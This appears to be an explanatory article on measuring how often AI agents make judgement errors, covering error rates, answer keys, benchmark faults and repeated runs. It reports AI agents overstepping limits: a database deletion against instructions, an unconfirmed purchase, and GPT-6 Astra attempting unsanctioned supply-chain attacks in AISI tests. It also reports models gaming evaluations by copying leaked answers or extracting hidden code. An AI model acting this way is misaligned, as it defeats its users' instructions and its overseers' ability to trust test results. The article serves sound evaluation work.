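# Measuring the probability of judgement errors in AI agents

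## Judgement errors and their probability

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as reading messages, searching records, running programs and sending payments. Most current agents consist of a large language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text) and a set of tools that the model can use. A decision is a point at which the agent takes one of several possible courses, such as approving or refusing a request, acting or first asking a person, or stopping or continuing.

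AI agents sometimes make wrong decisions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists three that became public. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without its user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice.

A judgement error is a decision that was wrong given what the agent knew, or could have found out, when it decided. Failures with other causes don't count. If an agent rightly approves a refund and a fault in the payment software then pays it twice, the shop loses money but the agent has made no judgement error. Motive doesn't matter, so an agent that misreads a rule and an agent that reads it correctly but breaks it have both made judgement errors.

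The words "could have found out" need a limit, or every surprise would count as an error. They cover a delivery record that the agent can open with one of its tools, but not the result of an investigation that the courier finishes a week later.

### Bad decisions and bad outcomes

Suppose an agent decides refund requests for an online shop. A customer reports a broken lamp and sends photographs, the order record fits the story, and the agent approves the refund. A month later the police find that the customer forged the photographs so well that no check available to the agent would have caught the forgery. The shop lost money, but the agent's decision was sound. Another customer claims that a parcel never came. The delivery record shows the customer's own signature, and the shop's policy is to refuse such claims unless the courier confirms a mistake. The agent approves the refund without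 opening the record. The courier later admits that a neighbour signed, so the customer was owed the refund. The decision was still a judgement error, because all the evidence available to the agent at the time supported refusing the claim.

In *Human Reliability Analysis*, a critical review of the methods engineers use to estimate human error, Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues (2009) note that people, too, can choose well on the evidence and still get an unwanted result through bad luck. They add that what one observer considers an unreasonable failure can seem reasonable to another, so error is partly socially defined. Anyone measuring errors therefore has to write down what counts as one before the counting starts, and without knowing how each case ended.

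A shop that assesses its AI agent only by counting losses and complaints measures a mixture of judgement and luck. Over thousands of cases much of the luck averages out, but a bias can remain, because a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses may leave without complaining and never appear in the figures.

### The refund agent and its 6%

Suppose that this agent (an invented one) faces three kinds of request. Of every 100:

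- 90 are straightforward, and the agent always decides them correctly.
- 8 involve conflicting evidence, for instance photographs that show damage and a courier's report that mentions none. The agent gets these wrong half the time. Given the same request again, it may well decide the other way.
- 2 come close to the deadline. The shop accepts returns for 30 days after delivery, but the agent counts the 30 days from the order. It refuses these customers every time, although the policy and the delivery date are both in front of it.

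The expected number of errors per 100 requests is 8 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 6. The agent's error rate, meaning the probability that a decision drawn from a stated population of decisions is a judgement error, is 6%. In general one multiplies the share of each kind of request by the probability of an error on that kind, and adds up the results:

error rate = 0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.06

The 6% probability of error reflects two sources of chance: which request arrives and how the agent decides it on that occasion. Six errors per 100 requests is an average, so one batch of 100 might contain three errors and the next one ten. Any particular customer's risk is 0%, 50% or 100%, depending on the request, rather than 6%.

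Every error counts equally toward the rate, whether the refund was for a pair of socks or a refrigerator, so severity needs a separate measure.

### What an error rate is relative to

An error rate is a probability that depends on four things: the population of decisions, the agent configuration, the conditions of use and the scoring rule. The agent configuration is the model together with its instructions, tools and surrounding software. Changing any one of the four alone can change the error rate, as these variations on the refund agent show.

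| What changes | Example | Expected errors per 100 requests | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The shop's ordinary mix of requests | 8 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 6 | 6% |
| Population | After the holidays, requests with conflicting evidence rise to 16 and requests near the deadline to 4 | 16 × 0.5 + 4 × 1 = 12 | 12% |
| Configuration | The shop adds an instruction to count the 30 days from delivery | 8 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 = 4 | 4% |
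| Conditions of use | The courier's database responds slowly, the agent often decides without waiting, and it gets three quarters of the conflicting cases wrong | 8 × 0.75 + 2 × 1 = 8 | 8% |
| Scoring rule | In 3 of the 90 straightforward cases the agent passes the request to staff needlessly, and the shop starts to count this as an error | 6 + 3 = 9 | 9% |

The model is the same in every row. Someone who reported "4%" and someone who reported "12%" could both be right about it.

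The effects can be just as large in real tests. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, partly on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that includes refunds and changed bookings. An earlier check had found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, such as wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues scored the same agents on only the 26 sound tasks, accuracy rose markedly, because part of the apparent error rate had come from mistakes in the test.

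The same researchers also varied the test conditions. They made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the returned data, and reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Most models coped well with the tool failures and new formats. Rewording the instructions had little effect on some models but made others much less accurate, a difference that a test with a single wording would be unlikely to reveal. The researchers ran each test with only one set of surrounding software, and they warn that another set could give different results.

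A recent finding depends on all four. On 28 September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, published a test in which a pre-release version of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra took a serious action that nobody had requested, outside its permitted scope, in 29.2% of simulated runs, against 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. (A run is one attempt by an agent at one test decision or task.) The decimals come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The conditions come from AISI's own paper, by Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, and they matter a great deal for what the percentages mean:

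- Population: difficult cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be open by accident. AISI generated the scenarios with guidance on which situations tend to bring the behaviour out.
- Configuration: the model at its highest reasoning effort, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity, switched off.
- Conditions of use: other language models simulated every tool and website, each run could last at most 200 turns, and an automatic message to go on and use its best judgement was the only reply when the model asked for permission.
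- Scoring rule: the headline figure covers runs in which the model tried to get malicious code into an outside software project, whether or not the simulated owner of the project accepted it. Language models did the grading, and researchers checked their work.

Some runs reached the turn limit before the model got that far, so a longer limit might have produced a higher figure. On the other hand, Souly and colleagues think the model may have behaved as it did partly because it noticed signs that it was in a simulation.

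AISI took the ten scenarios that had most often brought out the behaviour and added one line to the instructions, stating that anything not on the list of permitted targets was out of scope. Runs with unsanctioned actions against outside targets fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. These counts include earlier steps, such as setting up a fake identity, so they are not directly comparable with the 29.2%.

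Even the ranking of the two models depends on the test. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI used different evaluations, so the two results need not contradict each other. Neither gives a general probability that Astra oversteps its limits. AISI's 29.2% is good evidence that the model can do so under pressure and without its usual filters, but weak evidence of how often it would in ordinary office work.

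### Random and systematic errors

The refund agent's errors on conflicting evidence are random, meaning they occur in only some runs of the same decision. Its errors on the deadline are systematic, meaning they recur in every run. Of the six errors expected in 100 requests, four are random and two are systematic.

Random errors arise because a language model does not always give the same output for the same input. Some of this variation is deliberate, because a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each next word. But outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero. Rabanser and colleagues used that setting wherever the provider allowed it, and attribute the remaining differences to the machinery that runs the model, for example to rounding in the arithmetic and to how many other users' requests a server is handling at the same time.

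One run of each case is not enough to tell the two kinds of error apart. Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy alone does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random equally often. The difference matters to the shop because one added instruction may remove the deadline error altogether. Until someone adds it, every customer near the deadline is wrongly refused, however often they ask. When the evidence conflicts, there is no single misreading to correct, but a customer who complains and gets a fresh decision has an even chance of a correct one.

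Repeating a run is also a poor way to check whether its answers are correct. Running the whole batch twice and comparing the answers would reveal some of the random errors but none of the systematic ones, because the agent makes the same error on the deadline cases both times.

### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, reliability means getting the same answer again, and validity means measuring the right thing. Test-retest stability, which is how consistently an agent decides the same case when someone reruns it, is a form of reliability. The refund agent is fully reliable in this sense on the deadline cases, even though it decides every one of them wrongly.

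The distinction also applies to the test. Suppose the employee who writes down the correct decisions for the test also counts the 30 days from the order date. The test then marks the two wrongful refusals as correct and reports an error rate of about 4%, although the true rate is 6%. If the shop repeats the test with ten times as many requests, the result will still be about 4%, with less random variation. More data makes the test more reliable but not more valid, because validity depends on whether the answer key is right, whether the test requests resemble the real ones, and whether a good result predicts good outcomes in use (predictive validity).

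Engineers and some researchers who study agents use "reliability" more broadly. Rabanser and colleagues divide it into four parts: whether an agent behaves consistently, whether it withstands disturbances, whether its confidence matches its success, and how much harm its failures do. They concede that an agent could do well on consistency, robustness and confidence while pursuing goals that its user does not share. An agent can therefore score high on reliability, in either the broad or the narrow sense, and still make many wrong decisions.

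### The precedent of human reliability analysis

Engineers were estimating the probability of wrong decisions decades before AI agents existed. Human reliability analysis estimates how often the operators of a technical system will make errors and what the consequences will be. It began with the risk assessments of the US nuclear energy programme in the 1960s. According to Adhikari and colleagues, the first methods treated the operator as a component of the plant that could fail like a microchip or a beam.

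The basic quantity, human error probability, is the number of errors on a task divided by the number of opportunities to make one. If operators misread a gauge 3 times in 1,000 readings, the probability is 0.003. In the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), one of the earliest methods, analysts start with a nominal error probability for each task and adjust it for working conditions, called performance shaping factors. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) list workload, time pressure, experience and the quality of written procedures among the factors in such methods, and explain that they are applied as fixed multipliers. With an illustrative multiplier of 5 for severe time pressure, the probability of misreading the gauge rises from 0.003 to 0.015.

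Rare emergencies often produce too little data to estimate error probabilities by counting. *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)* (Xing, Parry and colleagues, 2017) takes its probabilities from a structured panel of experts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission developed the method with the Electric Power Research Institute. It has decision trees for the different ways a control-room crew can fail, such as missing a key alarm or misinterpreting a procedure. One of its aims was to reduce the differences between analysts who assess the same situation, which are a sign of how much the estimates depend on judgement.

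The fraction, especially its denominator, carries over to AI agents. Forty wrong refunds in a month would be an error rate of almost 6% if the agent had decided 700 requests, but less than 0.1% if it had decided 70,000. Tying each probability to a task and to working conditions also carries over.

The multipliers that human reliability analysis uses for stress or inexperience describe people, and there is no reason to expect them to predict how a language model responds to, for example, a reworded instruction. Evaluators of agents have to find out which conditions affect the error rate. They can do this by giving an agent the same decision a thousand times, with no memory of the earlier attempts, and counting the errors, which is impossible with a control-room crew.

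Two other differences make agents harder to assess. Crews vary in training and habit, so one crew may never make a mistake that another always makes, whereas a thousand copies of the refund agent all count the 30 days from the order date. The method of Xing and colleagues also assumes trained crews who carry out required responses in fixed roles, but an agent with general tools can do things that nobody thought to list. In AISI's test, the model came up with an attack on outside software that was not mentioned in the notes it received on possible next steps. Help Net Security reports that AISI concluded that past incidents are a valuable guide for testing, but that a full assessment also requires spotting kinds of failure that earlier models never showed.

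Xiao and colleagues criticise the standard methods of human reliability analysis for giving one operator one error probability, although serious accidents come from how a team works together. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the crew held on to a wrong reading of the reactor's state for nearly 138 minutes. An AI agent forms a similar team with the person who checks its work. If the refund agent errs on 6% of requests and a reviewer catches nine errors in ten, errors would remain in 0.6% of requests. But the reviewer's catch rate may have been measured before the agent arrived, and it can fall once the agent seems dependable. Adhikari and colleagues cite evidence that people take less care when a system does more to prevent errors, and cases in which each member of a team wrongly assumed that another had done the checking.

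## Choosing test decisions and deciding what counts as an error

To measure the refund agent's error rate, the shop needs a set of test requests and the correct decision for each one (the answer key). Preparing these takes more work than running the agent, and a fault in either can change the measured error rate as much as switching models would.

### Listing the kinds of decision

The shop should start by listing the kinds of decision the agent will face, because any kind it leaves out will probably get no test cases. Some entries come from the written policy, since every rule has cases near its boundary, such as requests that arrive around day 30. Others come from the agent's tools. If the agent can cancel orders as well as issue refunds, cancellations need their own entry.

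The list should also include customer behaviour. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, studied the records of 13 models on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The simulated customer keeps pressing for an exception to the rules in only some of these tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same overall score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and break the policy. A company with many insistent customers would therefore fare much worse with GPT-4 Turbo, which the overall score doesn't show.

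Rabanser and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that an agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions nobody listed in advance, so there is no fixed population of tasks for which to calculate a failure rate. This is a serious objection to any single error rate for a general assistant with access to the whole web. It is a weaker objection for the refund agent, whose requests all concern one shop's orders and end in one of a few actions. Even so, the list of request types needs an "other" category. If staff sort a month of real requests and 5% end up under "other", the shop at least knows what share of its requests the test hardly covers.

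### Real, handwritten and generated cases

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) gives conditions that together allow a test's error rate to be used as an estimate of the error rate on new cases. The test cases must be independent of the model, they must be drawn independently from the same population as the new cases, and there must be enough of them. The paper adds that weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes enough. The shop would break the first condition if it adjusted the agent's instructions until the agent passed every test request and then reported the error rate on those same requests.

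A random draw from last month's real requests comes closest to meeting the second condition. But someone has to prepare the records by restoring what the agent could have seen on the day and removing everything that came later, including the decision a staff member made. Records also have gaps, because people wrote them for colleagues who already knew the background.

Staff can write cases by hand for situations that rarely appear in the records. These cases reflect what the writer finds difficult, which may differ from what the agent finds difficult.

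A language model can easily generate hundreds of cases, but people still have to read them. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on emotional customers, has 580 generated tasks. Its developers automatically checked whether each task was solvable and consistent with company policy, and also reviewed every task by hand. They found that 101 tasks (17%) needed correction.

Variations on one case add less information than the same number of unrelated cases. The 201 tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of unwanted side effects, come from 47 templates, with names and details changed. The paper therefore uses the template, rather than the task, as the unit in its statistics. If an agent always passed or failed all versions of a template together, the 201 tasks would provide no more information than 47 would.

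### Oversampling and weighting

A random sample contains few rare cases. Only 2 in 100 of the shop's requests come close to the deadline, so a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none, and the shop would then miss the agent's one systematic error. The shop can instead include more of the rare kinds of request in the test than occur in real use, then weight the results for each kind by its share in real use. Statisticians call the result a stratified estimate.

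Suppose the shop tests 400 requests in this way:

| Kind of request | Share in real use | Tested | Errors | Error rate | Share × error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 90% | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Conflicting evidence | 8% | 200 | 96 | 48% | 3.84% |
| Near the deadline | 2% | 100 | 100 | 100% | 2% |
| All | 100% | 400 | 196 | 49% | 5.84% |

The agent got 49% of the test requests wrong, but that rate applies only to the shop's unusual choice of cases. The weighted estimate is 5.8%, close to the true rate of 6%.

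The shop can reuse the results when the mix of requests changes. After the holidays, when conflicting evidence rises to 16% of requests and deadline cases to 4%, the estimated overall error rate is 0.16 × 48% + 0.04 × 100%, or 11.7%. This works only if the error rate within each kind of request stays the same. The shop also has to sort requests by features visible beforehand, such as the delivery date, and never by whether the agent failed.

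Oversampling deadline cases leaves fewer tests for straightforward requests, so errors on those are easier to miss. An agent that got 3% of straightforward requests wrong would have about a 5% chance of deciding 100 of them without an error. If it did, the estimate of its overall error rate would be 2.7 percentage points too low, because straightforward requests are 90% of the total. The shop would have done better to test 20 deadline cases, enough to expose an error that happens every time, and to use the other 80 tests for straightforward requests.

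Decisions where mistakes do more harm deserve extra test cases even when they are common. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) separates steps that change something, such as cancelling a booking, from steps that only look something up. The changes made up 14 to 18% of all steps. With Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 96%, against 19% for each extra or missing lookup. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, since success on τ-bench depends on the final state of the database, which a needless lookup doesn't alter. But the final state also affects the customer, so it makes sense to concentrate tests on the steps that change it.

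### Fixing the correct decision

When a written rule settles a case, the answer key can follow the rule. For example, a request made 28 days after delivery is within a 30-day limit, regardless of anyone's opinion of it. Written rules provide answers with the least effort, and those answers are the easiest to check, though people still misapply the rules.

When evidence conflicts, someone has to judge the right answer, and the usual method is to ask a panel of experts. In *CUADebug* (2026), a study of why agents that operate a computer fail, two researchers separately examined each of 204 failed runs to find the first step that went wrong. When they disagreed, they discussed the run and recorded a joint answer. Their screen also showed a diagnosis proposed by an automated tool, which may have drawn both towards the same answer. The shop's experts should decide each request before they see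 what the agent did, using the same documents that the agent could open.

Under the definition of a judgement error, later facts cannot be used to decide an individual case, as the example of the neighbour who signed for a parcel shows. They can still prompt the experts to look again, perhaps at a delivery record that the experts overlooked and the agent could have opened. If a large share of the refunds that the experts approve turn out to be fraudulent, the policy itself may need to change.

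### When experts disagree

Even careful people disagree about correct answers. Kirgis and colleagues checked the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench for faults, and later found that Cuadron and colleagues had already done the same. The two teams judged nearly equal numbers of tasks faulty, 25 and 24, but agreed on only 41 of the 50 individual tasks. Two teams that each picked about half the tasks at random would have agreed on about 25.

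When experts disagree, the first step is to find out why. Sometimes one of them has overlooked a document, and a discussion resolves the disagreement. Sometimes the policy is unclear, for instance about whether a courier's report outweighs a photograph, and the shop has to clarify the policy before saying that the agent misapplied it.

Some cases will stay unresolved because reasonable people weigh the evidence differently. Forcing a majority vote on these cases hides the disagreement, and dropping them removes some of the hardest requests from the test. It is better to calculate the error rate twice, counting the disputed decisions first as correct and then as errors. Suppose that the experts cannot agree on 20 of the 200 requests with conflicting evidence, and that the agent gets 86 of the other 180 wrong. The overall error rate is 5.4% if all 20 disputed decisions count as correct and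 6.2% if they all count as errors. This range shows how much the result depends on the disputed decisions, and testing more requests of the same sort will not narrow it.

### Declining and handing over

The refund agent can also pass a request to staff. If every handover counted as correct, an agent that never decided anything would have a perfect record. But counting every handover as an error can penalise an agent for avoiding wrong decisions. Suppose the shop tells the agent to pass on all requests with conflicting evidence. Of every 100 requests, the agent now decides 90 correctly, passes on 8 and gets 2 wrong. Its error count would rise from 6 to 10, even though its wrong decisions fell from 6 to 2.

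Handovers therefore need a category of their own, and the answer key has to state where a handover is the right decision:

| Answer key | Agent approves | Agent refuses | Agent hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Correct | Judgement error | Needless handover |
| Refuse | Judgement error | Correct | Needless handover |
| Hand over | Judgement error | Judgement error | Correct handover |

The shop can then report both a 2% error rate and an 8% handover rate. It should also state that the agent errs on 2 of the 92 requests it decides itself, or 2.2%. The shop can choose whether to count a needless handover as an error, but it has to choose before the test.

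Some benchmarks already treat acting without asking as the error. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, 45 of the 201 tasks are ambiguous. In one of these, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan, but the mailbox holds two emails from her with the same subject. An agent that forwards either one without asking has made an unauthorised change.

Other tests do not make this distinction. *Veritas* (2026) examined 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 24 of the airline tasks, the correct solution changes nothing in the database, so the scoring program cannot distinguish an agent that rightly declined from one that did nothing. The confusion can also make an agent look less able than it is. Kirgis and colleagues describe a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI that had this problem because it scored refusals as failures.

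### Severity

Some mistakes are much larger than others, even on similar tasks. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, combine frequency and severity in a safety score:

safety = 1 − probability of a violation × expected severity of a violation

A violation is a breach of a rule set beforehand, such as charging the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. Each violation gets a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium or 1 for high, and a run with several violations gets the weight of its worst one. A language model identified the violations and rated their severity, so its mistakes also affect the score.

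Suppose that all six of the refund agent's errors are violations, and that the four on conflicting evidence are of low severity (0.25) and the two on the deadline are of high severity (1). The expected severity is (4 × 0.25 + 2 × 1) / 6 = 0.5, and the safety score is 1 − 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.97. The deadline error is a good one to correct first, because correcting it would reduce the error rate by a third but the expected harm by two thirds, from 0.03 to 0.01.

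The weights are a value judgement. With these weights, an agent that made 12 low-severity errors in 100 requests and no others would also score 0.97. A shop that considers a wrongful refusal fifty times as bad as a small overpayment, rather than four times, needs different weights. It could instead weight each error by its cost in money.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness, because the worst harm comes from rare events. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look excellent in an average. They therefore treat safety as a separate requirement that high scores on the other measures cannot offset.

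But the safety score is also an average, so it can hide the same thing. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks without known faults gives the most accurate of its 13 agents a safety score of 0.99. That agent broke a rule in about 2% of runs, with an average severity of 0.5. A shop that fears a particular disaster should separately count how often it happens.

### Faulty answer keys

Cuadron and colleagues found errors in τ-bench's answer key. In one shopping task, the key requires the agent to exchange an item for an identical one, which the store's policy forbids. In an airline task, the key awards a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only after a change or cancellation, and the customer wants neither. In another case, the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" and has two on file, but the scoring accepts only one.

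Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks and tested three models again:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first after the corrections. They also made vague instructions more specific, so part of the improvement may come from clearer tasks rather than fairer scoring.

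Removing the faulty tasks has a similar effect. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for all 50 original tasks, the accuracy of 13 agents ranges from 21.3% to 58.8%. On the 26 tasks left after removing the 24 faulty ones, it ranges from 32.1% to 83.1%.

Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 tasks they had judged faulty, nine for contradicting the policy, eight for ambiguous instructions and eight for errors in the database or the grading. This raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that agents solved an average of only 1.6% of the faulty tasks in all five attempts. This suggests that most of the faulty tasks were close to impossible, although a low figure was to be expected because the team had started its search with tasks that almost every agent failed.

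Searching among failures is an efficient way to find keys that reject correct decisions, particularly among tasks on which stronger models do worse than weaker ones. It cannot find keys that accept wrong decisions. The employee who counts the 30 days from the order date produces such a key, and the refund agent would pass every deadline case. To catch this, someone also has to check a sample of the passes. *Veritas* also checks that the reference solution passes its own test and that an agent that does nothing fails it, and any tester can do the same.

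Coding tests have similar problems. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended replacing that benchmark with SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks drawn from real software projects. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, some instructions are incomplete or misleading, and some tests check so little that an incomplete solution passes.

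An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. Software agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before they looked at the automatic analysis, and found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so some of those may be broken too. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post, reports an audit of the whole benchmark that found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, a narrower category than broken.

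The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can contribute at most 70 points to a score, so at least 10 of the 80.3 points came from broken tasks, where a pass is poor evidence of a correct solution.

### Leaked answers

A model can also pass a test by copying an answer it has found. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

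The Princeton researchers found three such leaks in their own set-up for GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and work with files. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes them and the repairs:

- The correct answer was in the same file as the question. The agent received only the question, but it could open the folder that held the file. The researchers removed the answer from the file.
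- The names of the folders that held attachments contained the word GAIA, which told the agent what test it was taking. The researchers changed the names.
- Copies of the benchmark, answers included, were on public websites, and in many cases the agent went straight to one. The researchers blocked the common sites.

A shop that builds its test from old requests runs the same risk. If the refund agent can open the customer's file, and the file still contains the staff's decision, the test measures whether the agent can copy that decision rather than whether it can judge the request.

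### Scoring cheating

Sometimes an agent exploits the test itself, and the tester has to decide how to count that run. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this decision in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same agent software.

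The estimate depends almost entirely on how those runs count:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, although the model and its behaviour are the same in every row. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

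Excluding the runs in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The tasks on which a model cheats are probably not a random selection, so excluding them changes the population of tasks as well as the sample size.

Under the definition of a judgement error, an agent that breaks a rule it could have read has made one, even if its final answer is correct. Suppose the refund agent discovers that requests marked "withdrawn by customer" never count against it, and starts marking difficult ones that way. Each false mark is an error, and the shop should report how many there were. If no instruction or policy ruled out the shortcut, the fault may lie with the test. METR believes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the shop should state its rules in the test as clearly as it would in real use.

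## Repeating decisions to measure stability

Once the shop has its test requests and answer key, it can run the refund agent on each request several times. Repeated runs separate random errors from systematic ones, which need different remedies. Adding new requests usually improves the precision of the measured error rate more than repeating the same ones.

### Why the same case gets different answers

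A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. When the temperature setting is above zero, the software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. At zero, it takes the most probable token, so in principle the same input always leads to the same output.

In practice the probabilities shift slightly, because rounding makes the last digit of a sum depend on the order of addition, which can change with the load on the server. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. The shift matters only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but a long run contains thousands of tokens, and each one depends on all the earlier ones.

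Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured where repeated runs of the same task first differ, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. With the model DeepSWE-preview at a temperature of 1.0, two runs typically first differed at the 5th token. At a temperature of zero they still differed, typically from the 56th token. In one pair of runs with another model, Qwen3-32B, the first 93 tokens were identical. The agent then planned to search for a piece of code in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

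The agent's environment also adds variation. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues list tool errors, limits on the number of requests, timeouts and unstable responses from outside services. τ-bench also simulates the customer, so two runs of the same task can contain different conversations.

### Identical repetition and rewording

The simplest retest repeats the case exactly. The tester restores the shop's records and clears the agent's memory before each run, because the agent would face a different case if the refund had already been paid. Any remaining difference between the decisions comes from chance.

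Another retest changes the wording of a request and keeps the facts. One version might read "The lamp arrived broken and I would like a refund", and another "lamp came smashed, money back pls". If the agent approves the first and refuses the second, the cause may be the wording or the agent's ordinary variation between runs. The refund agent gives different answers to a request with conflicting evidence in half of all pairs of identical runs, so one run of each version can't show which it was. The shop has to run each version several times and check whether the decisions differ more between versions than within them.

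Rewording can also show that an error that looks systematic depends on how the request is worded. Suppose the agent counted the 30 days from the order only when the customer mentioned the order date. If the shop repeated a request that mentioned it, the agent would get it wrong every time. Rewording the request to mention only the delivery would eliminate the error, which would suggest to the shop that mentioning the order date was the cause.

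Someone has to check that the reworded tasks mean the same as the originals. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of each task in the style of people typing quickly, and instructed it to preserve all the information. In one of their printed examples, the original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One reworded version replaces the description of the capital with Paris, which spares the agent two steps of reasoning.

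### Right at least once and right every time

Evaluators use two measures to summarise repeated runs. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of the same case succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If p is the probability that the agent decides a particular request correctly, then for that request

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

For the refund agent and five runs, this gives:

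| Kind of request | Share | p | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conflicting evidence | 8% | 0.5 | 0.969 | 0.031 |
| Near the deadline | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100% | 0.94 | 0.978 | 0.903 |

The bottom row is the average of the rows above it, weighted by their shares. Raising the overall 0.94 to the fifth power would give a pass^5 of 0.734, which is too low because it assumes every request carries the same 6% risk.

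pass@5 is useful when someone can recognise a correct result among the five, as a programmer can by testing the code. It is of little use to the shop, which would have five answers and no way of telling which is right. pass^5 is closer to what customers care about. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that approves the same refund request three times out of five. Two customers in identical circumstances could then get opposite answers, which exposes the airline to complaints and perhaps to legal claims.

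Suppose the agent decides a request correctly in four of five runs and the shop wants to estimate pass^3. There are ten ways to pick three of the five runs, and four of them contain only correct decisions, so the estimate is 0.4. Cubing the observed success rate instead gives 0.8³ = 0.51. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that this shortcut gives too high a result on average, because it in effect counts the same run more than once.

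Bjarnason and colleagues measured large gaps between the two quantities. Each of their agents combined a model with one of two sets of surrounding software, nano-agent and R2E-Gym:

| Agent | One run | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

The largest gain from one attempt to five, in any of their configurations, was 24.9 percentage points.

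The two measures can also show what kind of error a change to the agent has removed. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training on Thinkingbox, a benchmark with 507 tasks from five areas of business. Success in a single attempt rose by between 3.9 and 14.5 points, depending on the area. The share of tasks solved at least once in five or in twenty attempts did not change significantly, while the share solved every time appeared to rise. So the training seems to have reduced random errors far more than systematic ones. Although average success rose in every area, some individual tasks got worse. Among the 104 banking tasks, the success rate rose on 69 and fell on 28.

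### Outcome consistency

Rabanser and colleagues score how consistently an agent succeeds or fails on a task with the formula

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

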